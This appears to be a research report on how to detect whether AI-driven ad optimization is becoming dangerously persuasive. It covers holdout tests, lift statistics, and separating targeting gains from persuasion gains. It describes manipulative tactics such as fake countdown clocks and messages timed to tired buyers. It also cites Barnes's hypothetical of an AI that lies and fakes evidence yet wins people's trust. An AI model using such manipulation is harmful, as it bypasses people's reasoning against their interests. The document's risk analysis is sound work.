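# Warning signs that commercial persuasion optimization is becoming dangerous

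## What is being measured and what would count as dangerous

Commercial persuasion optimization is the use of automated systems to find which sales messages, sent to which people, produce the most purchases, sign-ups or app installs. Marketers call each of these actions a conversion, and they call an ad's words, images and offer its creative. An optimizer is any system that changes messages or their delivery to increase a measured result such as clicks or conversions. Meta, Google, Amazon and TikTok all run optimizers for their advertisers, and with large language models these systems have begun to write the ads as well.

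Most commercial persuasion optimization is ordinary commerce, such as finding people who were already looking for a tent and showing them one. The worry is that a system that tries many messages on millions of people and keeps whatever works might find ways of influencing people that work whether or not the purchase is good for them, and that also work on other subjects. Better matching and this kind of influence both appear in a company's accounts as higher sales.

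### How an optimizer works

A sales optimizer runs as a loop. A model generates messages, a delivery system picks who sees which one, and the platform records clicks and purchases. Engineers, or the software itself, then use that record to adjust the messages and the delivery.

*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes the message half of such a loop at Meta. The process starts with a text that a person wrote, such as a promotional email. A language model writes five variants, and a smaller model, trained on the results of earlier randomized tests, ranks them. The language model then uses the ranking to identify what separates the top from the bottom and writes five more. The system repeats this many times and passes the top text of each run to human reviewers. The main trial tested 40 of these AI-refined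 emails against 10 human-written ones on 5.1 million recipients, in three batches. Each email had an equal share of the first batch. After that, an email's share matched the current probability that it was the best of the fifty, so weak emails soon received little traffic.

The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1% above that of the best human-written one, and AI-refined emails took the top six places. Some of that gap may come from the AI having more attempts, since it had four entries for every human one, and only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human-written email. The email the ranking model rated highest finished 43rd. Only the live test identified the best email, and nobody had to understand why it worked.

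Other companies feed the results back into the writing model. At Alibaba, Chen, Ren and colleagues tested AI-written product titles against human-written ones, kept those that drew more clicks, and retrained the model to favour similar text (*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, 2025). A first version, trained on 50,000 such pairs, beat the human titles in only 42.1% of comparisons, because many pairs had too few views to be reliable. A version that gave more weight to large and repeatable wins raised the click-through rate (the share of views that end in a click) by 1.11%. Meta also trained its ad-writing model, AdLlama, on the performance of past ads.

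The delivery half predicts how likely each person is to click on each available ad or convert. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) describes one such system, in which a language model predicts which advertisers each user is likely to buy from. Its engineers tried training delivery on several outcomes. Training on views hurt engagement, and training directly on conversions was unstable because conversions are so rare.

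Advertisers now hand over most of these choices. Meta's Advantage+ can run a sales campaign from end to end, according to eMarketer's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*, and Meta's *Ads MCP Server* lets an outside AI agent create, edit and set up experiments on ads. The same pipeline has moved into chatbots. *CHO-Bench* (2026), which uses ChatGPT's ads as its example, describes a platform that ranks candidate ads by their fit with the conversation, runs an auction and places the winner within or beside the answer.

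### What an ad caused

Suppose a platform picks 200,000 people who seem likely to buy running shoes and randomly splits them into two equal groups. Only the first group can see a shoe shop's ad. A month later, 1,200 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second have bought the shoes. Because the split was random, the groups were alike at the start, so the ad accounts for the difference of 200 purchases, give or take some random variation. This experiment is called a holdout test, and the 200 extra purchases are the ad's causal lift, or two for every thousand people in the first group.

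The shop's sales dashboard may overstate the ad's effect. Suppose 900 of the 1,200 buyers saw or clicked the ad shortly before they paid, and the platform credits the ad with all 900 sales. At least 700 of those buyers would have bought the shoes anyway. This error can grow as the delivery system gets better at finding people who are about to buy, because the platform then credits the ad with more sales that would have happened without it.

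Google and Meta, the two largest ad platforms, both offer holdout tests. Google's *About Conversion Lift* defines lift as the difference in conversions between people who see the ads and people who do not. Meta's *Lift Study*, the technical guide to its Lift test, gives a sample result in which people who saw the ads made about 87,000 conversions, far more than the ads appear to have caused. The test group as a whole made about 104,413 conversions, and the control group, scaled up to the same size, made about 104,576. The estimated effect of the ads is minus 163 conversions, with a range from roughly minus 3,500 to plus 3,200. Even with more than two million people in the test group, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a small gain from a small loss.

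Statistical adjustment is a poor substitute for a randomized test. *Close Enough?* (2022) used data from 1,673 Facebook campaigns to check whether comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who did not could reproduce the results of randomized tests. These comparisons greatly overestimated the ads' effects. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median true lift was 5%, and estimates from one advanced machine-learning method missed the true figure by a median of 57 percentage points. For outcomes early in the customer's path, the median true lift was 29% and the median error was 115 points. The study had better data and models than any individual advertiser has.

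The Meta email trial randomized which message people received, so it shows that some subject lines cause more opens than others. But everyone in the trial received a message, and Lee and colleagues do not report purchase data, so the 45% gain in opens is compatible with a large effect on sales or none.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A shop can try to sell a mattress by informing, persuading or manipulating the customer. It informs when it supplies facts the customer can check and weigh, such as the price, the materials and the length of the guarantee. It persuades when it openly seeks a particular decision but leaves the customer to judge, for example by arguing that a firmer mattress suits a bad back, showing a well-rested couple and asking for the sale. It manipulates when it influences the customer by bypassing or weakening their reasoning, for example by creating false urgency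 with a countdown clock that restarts whenever it reaches zero.

The borders between these categories are blurred. The well-rested couple appeals to feeling and offers little argument. "Only two left" can be true and still manipulative if the system sends it at one in the morning to a customer whose record shows that she buys when she is tired. A useful test is whether the influence would still work if the customer knew how it worked. A guarantee still gives her a reason to buy after she learns that the shop mentions it because guarantees sell. The countdown clock loses its effect once she knows that it restarts. The test has a gap, though. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes suggests in her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* that fabricated video might sway people who know that it could be fake. Such influence would pass the test even though it bypasses reasoning.

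An optimizer whose only goal is to raise conversions will keep a misleading line that raises them, so manipulation can occur without anyone intending it. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese search company Baidu in which researchers trained an ad-writing model with different sets of rewards. They judged the results partly by a quality score that combines correctness, relevance to the product and avoidance of risky or exaggerated claims. With rewards for length and format only, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128% and the quality score was 0.881. Adding a reward for predicted conversions raised the rate to 0.450% but lowered the quality score to 0.658. When the researchers also rewarded variety and quality, the quality score rose to 0.935 and the predicted conversion rate fell to 0.184%.

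Those figures clearly show a pull away from accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of manipulation than they seem. A model predicted the conversion rates, so part of the jump may be text that scores well with the predictor but would not sell anything. A lower quality score can also mean irrelevance rather than deceit. Baidu deployed the system trained with all the rewards. In live use, it raised the share of viewings that end in a conversion by 9.19% over the earlier production model, and more of its texts passed the compliance check.

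Barnes traces the problem to the feedback. Asking people whether a text convinced them costs much less than having an expert check that it was right, so persuasion is easier to train than explanation. Sales data have the same defect, because they record a purchase the same way whether the buyer learned something, heard a good argument or fell for a countdown timer.

### What counts as dangerous

Under the working definition, an optimizer becomes dangerous when it lets its operator sway people against their considered interests, or on matters far from shopping, in ways they cannot easily notice or resist.

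A person's considered interests are what she would stand by if she had the relevant facts and time to think. Someone who sets a monthly limit on gambling and exceeds it because of a well-timed message has acted against those interests. Matters far from shopping include how to vote, whether to accept a medical treatment, and whom to believe. The condition that people have trouble noticing and resisting the persuasion separates it from a good sales pitch, which they can recognize and walk away from. Barnes describes what an extreme case might look like. People are warned that they are about to talk with an AI that may lie to them and show them fake evidence. If about half of them still came away trusting the AI more than their other sources of information for at least the next few days, the AI would have what Barnes calls highly competent persuasion.

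Higher sales alone do not meet this definition. A price cut, a sharper photograph, or an ad that finally reaches the people who needed the product all raise sales too. Harmful sales do not always meet it either. If a plainly worded ad sells cigarettes to someone who knows exactly what he is buying, he may be badly harmed, but by the cigarettes rather than the persuasion.

Sellers can object that considered interests can't be observed, and that the purchase itself is the best evidence of what the buyer wanted. That is a fair presumption for most purchases. It is weakest when buyers cancel, ask for refunds or later say they regret the purchase, all of which can be counted. Another objection is that the definition focuses on strong effects on individuals, when weak effects on very many people might matter as much. Two extra purchases per thousand is good business and shows little influence on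 any one person, but the same rate of changed votes could settle a close election. This is one reason the definition treats matters far from shopping separately.

### Why commerce might give early warning

Barnes argued early on that the market would pay for persuasive AI. Companies spent roughly $400 billion on digital advertising in 2020, and a small fraction of that would finance a major research programme. Ad tests supply a training signal almost for free. Even without such tests, she estimated, $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid participants who then report their opinions. In her pessimistic scenario for five years ahead, marketers would pay companion chatbot makers to have the bots promote products. Those five years have now passed. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) is a study of marketing to children for the advocacy group Center for Digital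 Democracy. By its count, seven of nine large AI and platform companies already put ads into AI chats or use chats to target ads elsewhere, or probably do.

Barnes had doubts of her own, because people evolved among others who tried to manipulate them, which should make easy tricks rare, and because attempts at mass political persuasion had mostly shown small effects. She also doubted that a rich industry would necessarily do good research, since the protein-structure program AlphaFold came from the AI company DeepMind rather than a drug company.

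The case for watching commerce in particular rests on four premises.

1. Sellers have the money and the feedback to find strong persuasion early. Meta alone took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported, and $63.06 billion of it came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). The doubt is that the plentiful feedback consists of clicks and opens, while purchases may be too sparse to teach a system much about what moves people to act.

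2. Sellers measure causal effects. Holdout tests are a standard product of the largest platforms, so a rise in persuasive power would leave a trace in numbers that already exist. Yet Google and Meta both restrict access to these tests, and the optimizers at Meta, Alibaba and Baidu described above steered by opens, clicks and predicted conversions, none of which is causal lift.

3. The skill would carry over to other subjects. The models that write ads are general language models, and whatever they pick up about urgency, flattery or trust might serve a political campaign as well as a shoe shop. Against this, what an optimizer learns may be narrow, and Lee and colleagues decline to claim that their ranking model would transfer unchanged even to another advertiser.

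4. The signs would appear before severe harm. Purchases are frequent, mostly small and often reversible, so an unusual power over people could show itself there while the damage was still slight. But a new general-purpose model might bring the power all at once, and its first serious user might not be a seller.

The argument depends on all four claims. If skill at commercial persuasion does not transfer to other areas, a rising causal lift is a matter for consumer protection and is weak evidence about elections or public belief. If sellers do not measure causal effects, their power to persuade could grow without anyone having the figures to show it.

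### What makes a good warning sign

A good warning sign appears when the danger is present and not otherwise. It comes early enough for someone to act, and it is visible to someone who is free to speak about it.

Revenue does well on one of these counts but fails on another. Anyone can read Meta's accounts, and EconoTimes reports that its advertising revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026. Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each, which together account for nearly all of the rise. The number of ads doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. The higher price might reflect stronger persuasion, but it might equally reflect better targeting or more bidders.

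Because dangerous optimizers are presumably rare, even a fairly accurate warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 optimizers are dangerous, and a sign appears in 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 dangerous optimizers and 99 harmless ones, so only one in twelve alarms will be real. A stricter cut-off would remove many of the false alarms, but it would also miss some dangerous optimizers or catch them later. AI developers face the same trade-off when they set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards.

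A warning sign must also be visible to people outside the company, and a sign that meets every other requirement may not be. Kopp complains that outsiders cannot inspect the persuasive strategies that companies' systems discover. Her study argues for regulation and interprets the evidence in that light, but the platforms' own documents partly support her on this point, since an advertiser who wants a holdout test from Meta or Google has to ask a company representative for access. An analyst inside the platform may see a worrying result years before anyone else and be under contract not to mention it.

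## Extra purchases per person in holdout tests

If commercial optimizers were gaining power over people, their ads should cause more purchases per person reached. Holdout tests measure these extra purchases, called lift, so rising lift per person is the most direct of the proposed warning signs. Lift measures how strongly an ad influences people but not how, so an ad that explains a useful product well can score as high as one that tricks its viewers. Advertisers also usually report lift in other units, and those figures can rise while lift per person falls. Purchases vary so much from person to person that only very large tests can detect a moderate change in lift.

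### Three ways to state one result

Suppose a shop runs a holdout test in which everyone in the ad group sees the ad. Over the next month, 1.00% of the holdout group buys the product and 1.08% of the ad group does. The shop can state the result in any of these ways:

- Lift per person = share of the ad group that buys − share of the holdout group that buys. Here it is 0.08 percentage points, or 8 extra purchases per 10,000 people.
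- Percentage lift = lift per person ÷ share of the holdout group that buys. Here it is 8%.
- Cost per extra customer = ad spending ÷ (lift per person × people reached). If the shop spent $40,000 to reach a million people, it gained 800 extra customers at $50 each.

*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) uses extra conversions per dollar, the inverse of cost per extra customer, because that cost is undefined when an ad has no effect.

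These measures can move in opposite directions. The table below uses invented figures for a campaign that reaches a million people.

| Situation | Holdout group buys | Ad group buys | Lift per 10,000 people | Percentage lift | Ad spending | Cost per extra customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1.00% | 1.08% | 8 | 8% | $40,000 | $50 |
| Ad prices halve | 1.00% | 1.08% | 8 | 8% | $20,000 | $25 |
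| Product becomes popular, ad prices rise | 2.00% | 2.10% | 10 | 5% | $60,000 | $60 |
| Product loses popularity, ad prices fall | 0.50% | 0.56% | 6 | 12% | $24,000 | $40 |

When the product loses popularity, the shop's reports look excellent because percentage lift rises by half and each extra customer costs $10 less. But the ad now wins only 6 extra customers per 10,000 people, down from 8. When the product becomes popular, the ad wins more extra customers, but percentage lift falls and each one costs more. Real ad prices also change, though more slowly than in the table. Meta said in its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that its average price per ad had risen 10% in a year.

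Lift per person is the closest measure of what the warning sign should track, because it counts people who did something they would not otherwise have done. Its main weakness is that it is an average. A rise from 8 to 10 extra purchases per 10,000 people could mean that everyone has become very slightly easier to persuade, or that one person in a hundred has become two percentage points more likely to buy while nobody else has changed, which would be much more worrying.

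### Who counts as reached

In a real campaign, many people in the ad group never see the ad. Some don't open the app during the campaign, and for others, rival advertisers win every auction. In the median Facebook test that *Close Enough?* examined, 23% of the ad group never saw the ad.

The simplest response is to compare everyone who was eligible for the ad with everyone in the holdout group, which statisticians call intent-to-treat. The comparison is fair because chance alone decided who was in each group, but eligible people who never saw the ad dilute the result. If an ad causes 8 extra purchases per 10,000 viewers and half of the eligible people see it, the comparison shows 4 per 10,000. Dividing by the share who saw the ad brings the figure back to 8 but also doubles the random error.

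A more precise method compares the people who saw the ad with the people in the holdout group who would have seen it. Researchers used to identify the second group by showing the holdout group a charity ad and treating whoever saw it as the match for the real ad's viewers. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) explains why this fails on modern platforms. The delivery system sends each ad to the people most likely to respond to it, so if the real ad is for designer shoes and the charity rescues sea turtles, the test compares people interested in shoes with people interested in turtles.

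Their solution is a simulated auction. When someone in the holdout group loads a page, the platform works out whether the shoe ad would have won the space. If so, it records a "ghost" ad and shows the person the ad that wins without the shoe ad. The analyst then compares people who saw the shoe ad with people who have a recorded ghost ad. On networks where a website can refuse an ad after the auction, the platform runs the simulation for both groups and compares everyone it predicted would see the ad, whether or not they saw it.

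Johnson and colleagues note that sometimes 3% or less of eligible users see an ad. At 3%, comparing everyone eligible would take about 33 times as many people as the ghost method for the same precision, if viewers and non-viewers buy about equally often. They tried the method on an online sports retailer's retargeting campaign, which showed ads to people who had already looked at the retailer's products. The ads raised site visits by 17% and purchases by 11%, so at least some of these likely buyers would have bought less without them.

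Facebook's tests borrow from both approaches. People in the holdout group see the runner-up ad, as with ghost ads, but the comparison covers everyone for whom the tested ad entered at least one auction. Facebook can then divide the difference in purchases per person by the share of the test group who saw the ad to estimate its effect on viewers.

The choice between lift per eligible person and lift per viewer matters for a warning sign because each can rise for a reason unrelated to persuasion. Lift per eligible person rises by half if the share who see the ad grows from 50% to 75%, even when the effect on each viewer stays the same. Lift per viewer avoids that problem, but it rises whenever the delivery system gets better at choosing people who respond.

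Both figures also depend on what the holdout group sees instead of the shop's ad. If a competitor's ad fills the space and wins over some of the shop's customers, the holdout group buys less from the shop, and the shop's lift looks larger. A shop's lift could therefore rise because its rivals' ads improved.

### How many people a trend requires

Suppose the shop repeats its test a year later. In the holdout group, 1.00% of people buy, as before, but in the ad group 1.10% now do. Lift has risen by a quarter, from 8 to 10 extra purchases per 10,000 people. To know whether the rise is real, the shop has to compare four purchase rates, each with random error.

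By the usual standard, the test should have at most a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none, and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). The number of people each group needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The change in lift, d, is 0.0002. Each v is the variance of purchases in one group, p × (1 − p), where p is the share of the group that buys. The four variances are 0.0099, 0.0107, 0.0099 and 0.0109, which add up to 0.0414. The test therefore needs about 8.1 million people in each group, or more than 32 million in all.

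A first-year test needs about 250,000 people per group to show that the ad works at all. Detecting the change in lift between that test and a second one takes 32 times as many, or about 8 million per group. The change is a quarter the size of the original lift, which multiplies the required number by 16, and the second test adds its own random error, which doubles it.

Few tests are that large. The median test in *Close Enough?* had about 7.4 million people, with only 10% in the holdout group because advertisers dislike giving up sales. Two tests with that size and split would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise from 8 to 10. Lift would have to reach about 13 for them to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

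Big jumps in lift are much easier to detect. Half a million people per group would be enough to detect a doubling from 8 to 16, so a series of holdout tests could catch an optimizer that suddenly became far more persuasive, which is the case that matters most. Slow growth would be harder to detect. At 10% a year, lift takes about seven years to double, and most companies' tests would show nothing unusual for the first few of those years.

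Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. The median confidence interval for the return on that spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not tell a 50% loss from a 50% profit.

An earlier version of the study, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical retail campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person. Average sales per person over the period are $7, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ, is $75. Most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. The test statistic is

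t = √(N ÷ 2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation)

where N is the number of people in each group. With a million people in each group, t is 3.3, and the test will almost certainly detect the effect. With 100,000 in each, t is about 1, and the test will miss this healthy return 74% of the time.

In this campaign the standard deviation is about ten times the average, a ratio that Lewis and Rao found at many retailers. The invented shop with a 1% purchase rate has the same ratio, so its need for millions of people is not unusual. Spending is, if anything, harder to track than the number of buyers. The retailer would need about 23 million people in each of the four groups to detect a 25% rise in the ad's effect, from 35 cents to about 44. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not hold for small firms or new products, where an ad can make a bigger difference relative to ordinary sales.

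When a small test finds a significant effect, its estimate also tends to be too high, because it usually would not have passed the threshold unless random error had pushed it upward. A series that included only tests with significant results would overstate lift in every year, and most in the years with the smallest tests. If tests then grew larger, reported lift would fall even if the ads worked as well as before.

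### What large collections of tests show

The Facebook experiments in *Close Enough?* are among the best public evidence on normal levels of lift. Brett Gordon and Florian Zettelmeyer of Northwestern University and Robert Moakler of Meta drew a random sample of large American tests that began between November 2019 and March 2020. Each test had at least a million people in its ad group, and each outcome had at least 5,000 conversions in that group. The sample contains 663 pairs of ad and holdout groups from 563 experiments. There are 1,673 results because many advertisers tracked several outcomes.

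Among people who saw an ad, the median effect was about 30 extra conversions per 10,000 for early steps such as viewing a product page, about 10 for middle steps such as adding an item to a cart, and only about 2 for late outcomes, which include purchases, app launches and registrations. Compared with that last median, the shop in the example, with 8 extra purchases per 10,000, has a rather effective ad. About 40% of the lifts for late outcomes were statistically indistinguishable from zero. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) reports a median lift in conversions of 8% on Google's display network.

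Across all the Facebook results, the median percentage lift was 9% but the mean was 52%, because a few campaigns had very large lifts. The yearly mean could therefore jump just because a few unusual advertisers ran tests that year, so the median would be a safer basis for a trend.

The researchers also tried two ways of estimating lift without a holdout group, using more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. Matching compares people who saw the ad with people who didn't but were about as likely to see it. The machine-learning method predicts how likely each person was to see the ad and how likely they were to buy, and uses both predictions to correct the comparison. The table gives the median lift by each method.

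| Outcome | Holdout test | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The methods fail because a person's chance of seeing an ad depends on the details of thousands of auctions, most of which Facebook does not store. The errors were larger for campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Adjusted estimates, like sales dashboard figures, could therefore rise every year as ad delivery improves, even if the ads' real effect stayed flat.

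In their 2026 paper, Gordon and colleagues treated each holdout test as a single example and trained a model to predict a campaign's lift per dollar. The model used facts that any campaign produces, such as the share of the audience that saw the ad, the share that converted, and the number of people who clicked the ad shortly before buying. The data were 2,226 results from 998 experiments, which overlap with the earlier sample and come from the same four months. For campaigns the model had not seen, its predictions explained 88% of the variation in extra conversions per dollar, compared with 19% for a simple count of conversions within seven days of a click. That count overstated the true effect by a third on average, and for travel companies it was twice the true figure.

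The method would let a platform estimate lift for campaigns that never ran a test, and Amazon already uses a version of it. But it has a serious flaw as a warning sign because it assumes that clicks and purchases will keep relating to lift as they did in past tests. When Gordon and colleagues trained the model on tests from 2019 and applied it to tests from early 2020, it explained 60% of the variation, compared with 81% for a model trained on other tests from 2020. An optimizer that found a new way of influencing people might break the relationship the model relies on, and the predictions could then miss the new influence.

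### Delivery that aims at lift

Meta now uses such predictions to decide who sees an ad. Under its standard setting, Meta credits an ad with a purchase if the buyer saw it within a set period of one to seven days, according to the trade site Social Media Today. The delivery system then looks for people likely to make purchases that fit this rule. Advertisers can instead choose incremental attribution, which directs delivery toward conversions that would not have happened without the ad, according to Jon Loomer's *New Incremental Attribution Details*, a post on a blog about Meta advertising. Gordon and colleagues write that Meta built the model for this option separately from their work but with similar methods, using a large set of past holdout tests.

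Suppose Ana has a 20% chance of buying without the ad and a 21% chance with it, while Ben's chances are 2% and 5%. The standard setting ranks Ana higher because she is much more likely to buy after seeing the ad. The incremental setting ranks Ben higher because the ad raises his chance of buying by three percentage points and hers by only one.

Incremental attribution optimizes for predicted lift rather than opens, clicks or predicted conversions. If the prediction is reasonably accurate, lift per viewer will rise when advertisers adopt the setting, even if the ads stay the same. Whether that is harmless depends on who buys only because of the ad. Some of these buyers will never have heard of a product they turn out to like, and others will be easy to push. Purchases from both groups count as lift, so the setting has no built-in basis for distinguishing between them.

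Meta said that advertisers who tested the setting saw incremental conversions improve by more than 20% on average, according to Jon Loomer's *Meta Announces Incremental Conversions Attribution Setting*. The trade site PPC Land reported that seven months after the launch, advertisers were using it at a rate worth billions of dollars a year.

Independent tests give more mixed results. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) compares the two settings using experiments Haus ran for its clients. Haus sells such experiments, so it has a commercial interest in results that make advertisers want to test again. For each experiment, Haus divided the extra return per dollar under the incremental setting by that under the standard one. The typical ratio was 0.80 in the year from July 2024, meaning the incremental setting did worse, and 1.26 in the year from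 July 2025.

This increase is only weak evidence that the system is learning to persuade people, or at least to find people it can persuade. Haus gives 80% ranges of 0.58 to 1.10 for the first year and 1.11 to 1.43 for the second. A rough calculation from those ranges suggests that a difference this large would appear about one time in eleven even if nothing had changed. Some tests ran both settings side by side with equal budgets, but others compared a brand's incremental campaign with separate tests of its standard campaigns, so other differences could have affected the results.

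The mix of brands also changed. Based on the published averages, the share of brands that sell only directly to consumers seems to have grown from about a quarter of the sample to about 70%. Their ratio rose from 0.94 to 1.38, while the ratio for brands that also sell through other channels rose from 0.76 to 1.02. If the direct-only share had stayed at a quarter, the second year's overall ratio would have been about 1.10. Haus says the change in mix explains part of the rise. It also found that among brands that tested more than once, some improved and others declined.

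Even a solid rise in this ratio would not show that ads influenced each person more, because the ratio compares extra purchases per dollar. Suppose a $40,000 campaign on the standard setting reaches a million people and causes 8 extra purchases per 10,000, or 800 in all. On the incremental setting, the same budget reaches 1.44 million people because they are cheaper to reach, and causes 7 extra purchases per 10,000, or 1,008 in all. The ratio is then 1.26, although the ad has less effect on each person. The ratio would also rise if the standard setting got worse.

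### A series that could show a real rise

None of these sources tracks lift per person over time. Both sets of Facebook experiments cover the same four months, before advertisers had large language models to write their ads. Haus covers two years but compares results per dollar across settings. Meta told investors in October 2025 that conversions, weighted by their value to advertisers, were growing faster than the number of ads shown. This claim is about conversions per ad and has no holdout group for comparison, so better delivery alone could explain it.

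If a company did track lift per person, the figure could rise for many harmless reasons. A better product, a lower price, or showing the ad to each person more often can make the same ad more effective. Haus found that the advertisers who run tests change from year to year, which could also raise the measured lift.

Better tracking can also raise measured lift without any change in what people do. If a platform records 70% of purchases one year and 90% the next, a true lift of 10 purchases per 10,000 people will appear to rise from 7 to 9. Percentage lift is a useful check because it stays the same when the platform misses an equal share of purchases in both groups. Some tracking errors are less regular. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that a fault in its testing system had given advertisers wrong conversion figures for about a year.

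Excluding these explanations would take a series designed for the purpose, with fixed products, a fixed population and a permanent holdout group.

The tests should use ordinary products that change little, such as toothpaste or printer paper, sold at the same prices by the same shops each year. If a product's price changes, the tests should leave it out that year. They should count purchases from the shops' own sales records, so that changes in the platform's tracking do not affect the results. The number of ads each person can see should also stay the same.

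Each year, the tester would draw a random sample from the same group, such as all adult users in one country, and weight it by age, sex and time spent on the platform to keep the mix of people constant. The comparison should include everyone in the sample, not only those who saw an ad, because otherwise who is counted would depend on how the delivery system targets ads.

The holdout has to be permanent because ordinary tests choose new groups each time. Someone in this year's holdout group may have seen last year's ads and still be buying because of them, which makes this year's lift look smaller. People in a permanent holdout never see the ads for a given product while the series of tests runs, and the tester randomly assigns each newcomer to a group. The two groups might still become different if people lose their group assignment when they open new accounts, so the tester would need to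 check each year that the groups remain alike.

Such a series could involve far fewer than 32 million people if the tester followed 40 products at once. The tester would assign each person to the ad group for a random half of the products and to the holdout group for the rest, so everyone would provide evidence about all 40. If buying one product is mostly unrelated to buying another, about 200,000 people per group for each product would measure the average lift as precisely as 8 million would for a single product. The series would then need about 400,000 people a year. This design would detect a general rise in persuasive power, but not a rise confined to one product. The tester would have to publish every result, because selecting successful tests would exaggerate the lift.

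A rise in this series would be hard to explain by changes in prices, tracking or the set of advertisers. It could still come from rivals' ads, or from a delivery system that got better at choosing who in the sample sees each ad and when.

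## Separating better persuasion from better targeting

Lift per person can rise because the delivery system reached more responsive people (the targeting gain) or because the messages became more effective on the same people (the persuasion gain). The proposed warning sign is a persuasion gain that grows faster than the targeting gain. Companies rarely publish figures that separate the two, and the most common kind of ad experiment mixes them.

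### Average lift as a sum

Suppose an ad reaches two types of people, some responsive and some less so. Its average lift is

average lift = s₁ × e₁ + s₂ × e₂

where s is each type's share of the people reached and e is the effect of the message on that type. With more types, the sum has more terms.

Suppose an ad causes 4 extra purchases per 1,000 responsive people and 1 per 1,000 other people. If its audience is split evenly between the two groups, the average is 2.5 per 1,000. A year later, the average is 3.4. The delivery system may have raised the responsive share of the audience to 80%, since 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. Or the audience may have stayed evenly split while a new message raised the effects on the two groups to 5.2 and 1.6, since 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 1.6 is also 3.4.

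In this example, better targeting and better persuasion both raise the ad's average effect by 36%. With better targeting, the ad reaches fewer people who ignore it, but nobody is easier to persuade than before. With better persuasion, the message has 30% more effect on responsive people and 60% more on everyone else.

If both changes happen together, the average is 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 4.48, a rise of 1.98. That rise has three parts:

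- Targeting gain = change in each share × old effect, summed over the types: 0.3 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.9.
- Persuasion gain = old share × change in each effect, summed: 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.
- Interaction = change in share × change in effect, summed: 0.3 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

The interaction arises because the new message adds most among responsive people and the new delivery reaches more of them, so it can't be credited to either change alone. Lift would fall by 1.08 if the old message came back, so the copywriters could claim that much of the rise. The delivery engineers could claim the same amount, because lift would also fall by 1.08 if the old delivery came back. The two claims add up to 2.16, more than the whole rise, because both include the interaction.

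The result also depends on how finely the analyst can sort people. Suppose she knows only their age and sex, and the delivery system gets better at finding responsive people within each group. Each group's share of the audience stays the same, so the targeting gain looks like a rise in the message's effect. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, treat a person's type as a product of everything the platform knows about them. Advertisers cannot see these types, and the platform may be unable to list them, so measuring the two gains separately takes an experiment.

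Even perfectly separating persuasion gains from targeting gains would not show which influence is harmful. Stating a guarantee more plainly can produce a harmless persuasion gain, and sending the same message when a customer is tired can produce a harmful targeting gain. The ratio of the two gains can also mislead, because even a tiny persuasion gain will exceed the targeting gain once targeting stops improving. The size of the persuasion gain therefore matters more than the ratio.

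### Gains from delivery

The best evidence on targeting gains comes from *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024), which reports experiments that kept the ads the same and changed only the delivery. The experiments ran for one week in the autumn of 2021 on live Facebook and Instagram campaigns. The main sample contains 70,909 experiments, with advertisers in more than 160 countries.

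The researchers took two random slices of each campaign, each with 5% of the audience and 5% of the budget. In one slice, Meta showed the ads to people it expected to buy, based on purchase records that advertisers' websites and apps send to Meta. In the other, it showed the same ads to people it expected to click. Each slice had its own 10% holdout group because the two delivery rules choose different people, who might buy at different rates even without ads.

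The median campaign gained 26.2 extra customers per $1,000 when delivery was aimed at purchases, at $38.16 each. When delivery was aimed at clicks, it gained 6.2 fewer, at $49.93 each. With the same ads, switching from click delivery to purchase delivery therefore increased extra customers per dollar by about 31%.

The gain in lift per person was probably larger, because each person cost more to reach under purchase delivery. For what should have been the same budget, purchase delivery reached a median of 6,911 people per campaign, compared with 8,384 for click delivery. Combining these medians suggests that lift per person was roughly 60% higher under purchase delivery, though the estimate is imprecise because the medians come from different distributions.

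The median ad group under purchase delivery in this experiment contained only seven buyers, too few to learn much from any single campaign, so the researchers pooled the results to estimate how much the true effects varied after accounting for noise. They found that about 10% of campaigns would have done better with click delivery. Their explanation is that purchase delivery sometimes spends money on people who were going to buy anyway, while click delivery reaches a broader group.

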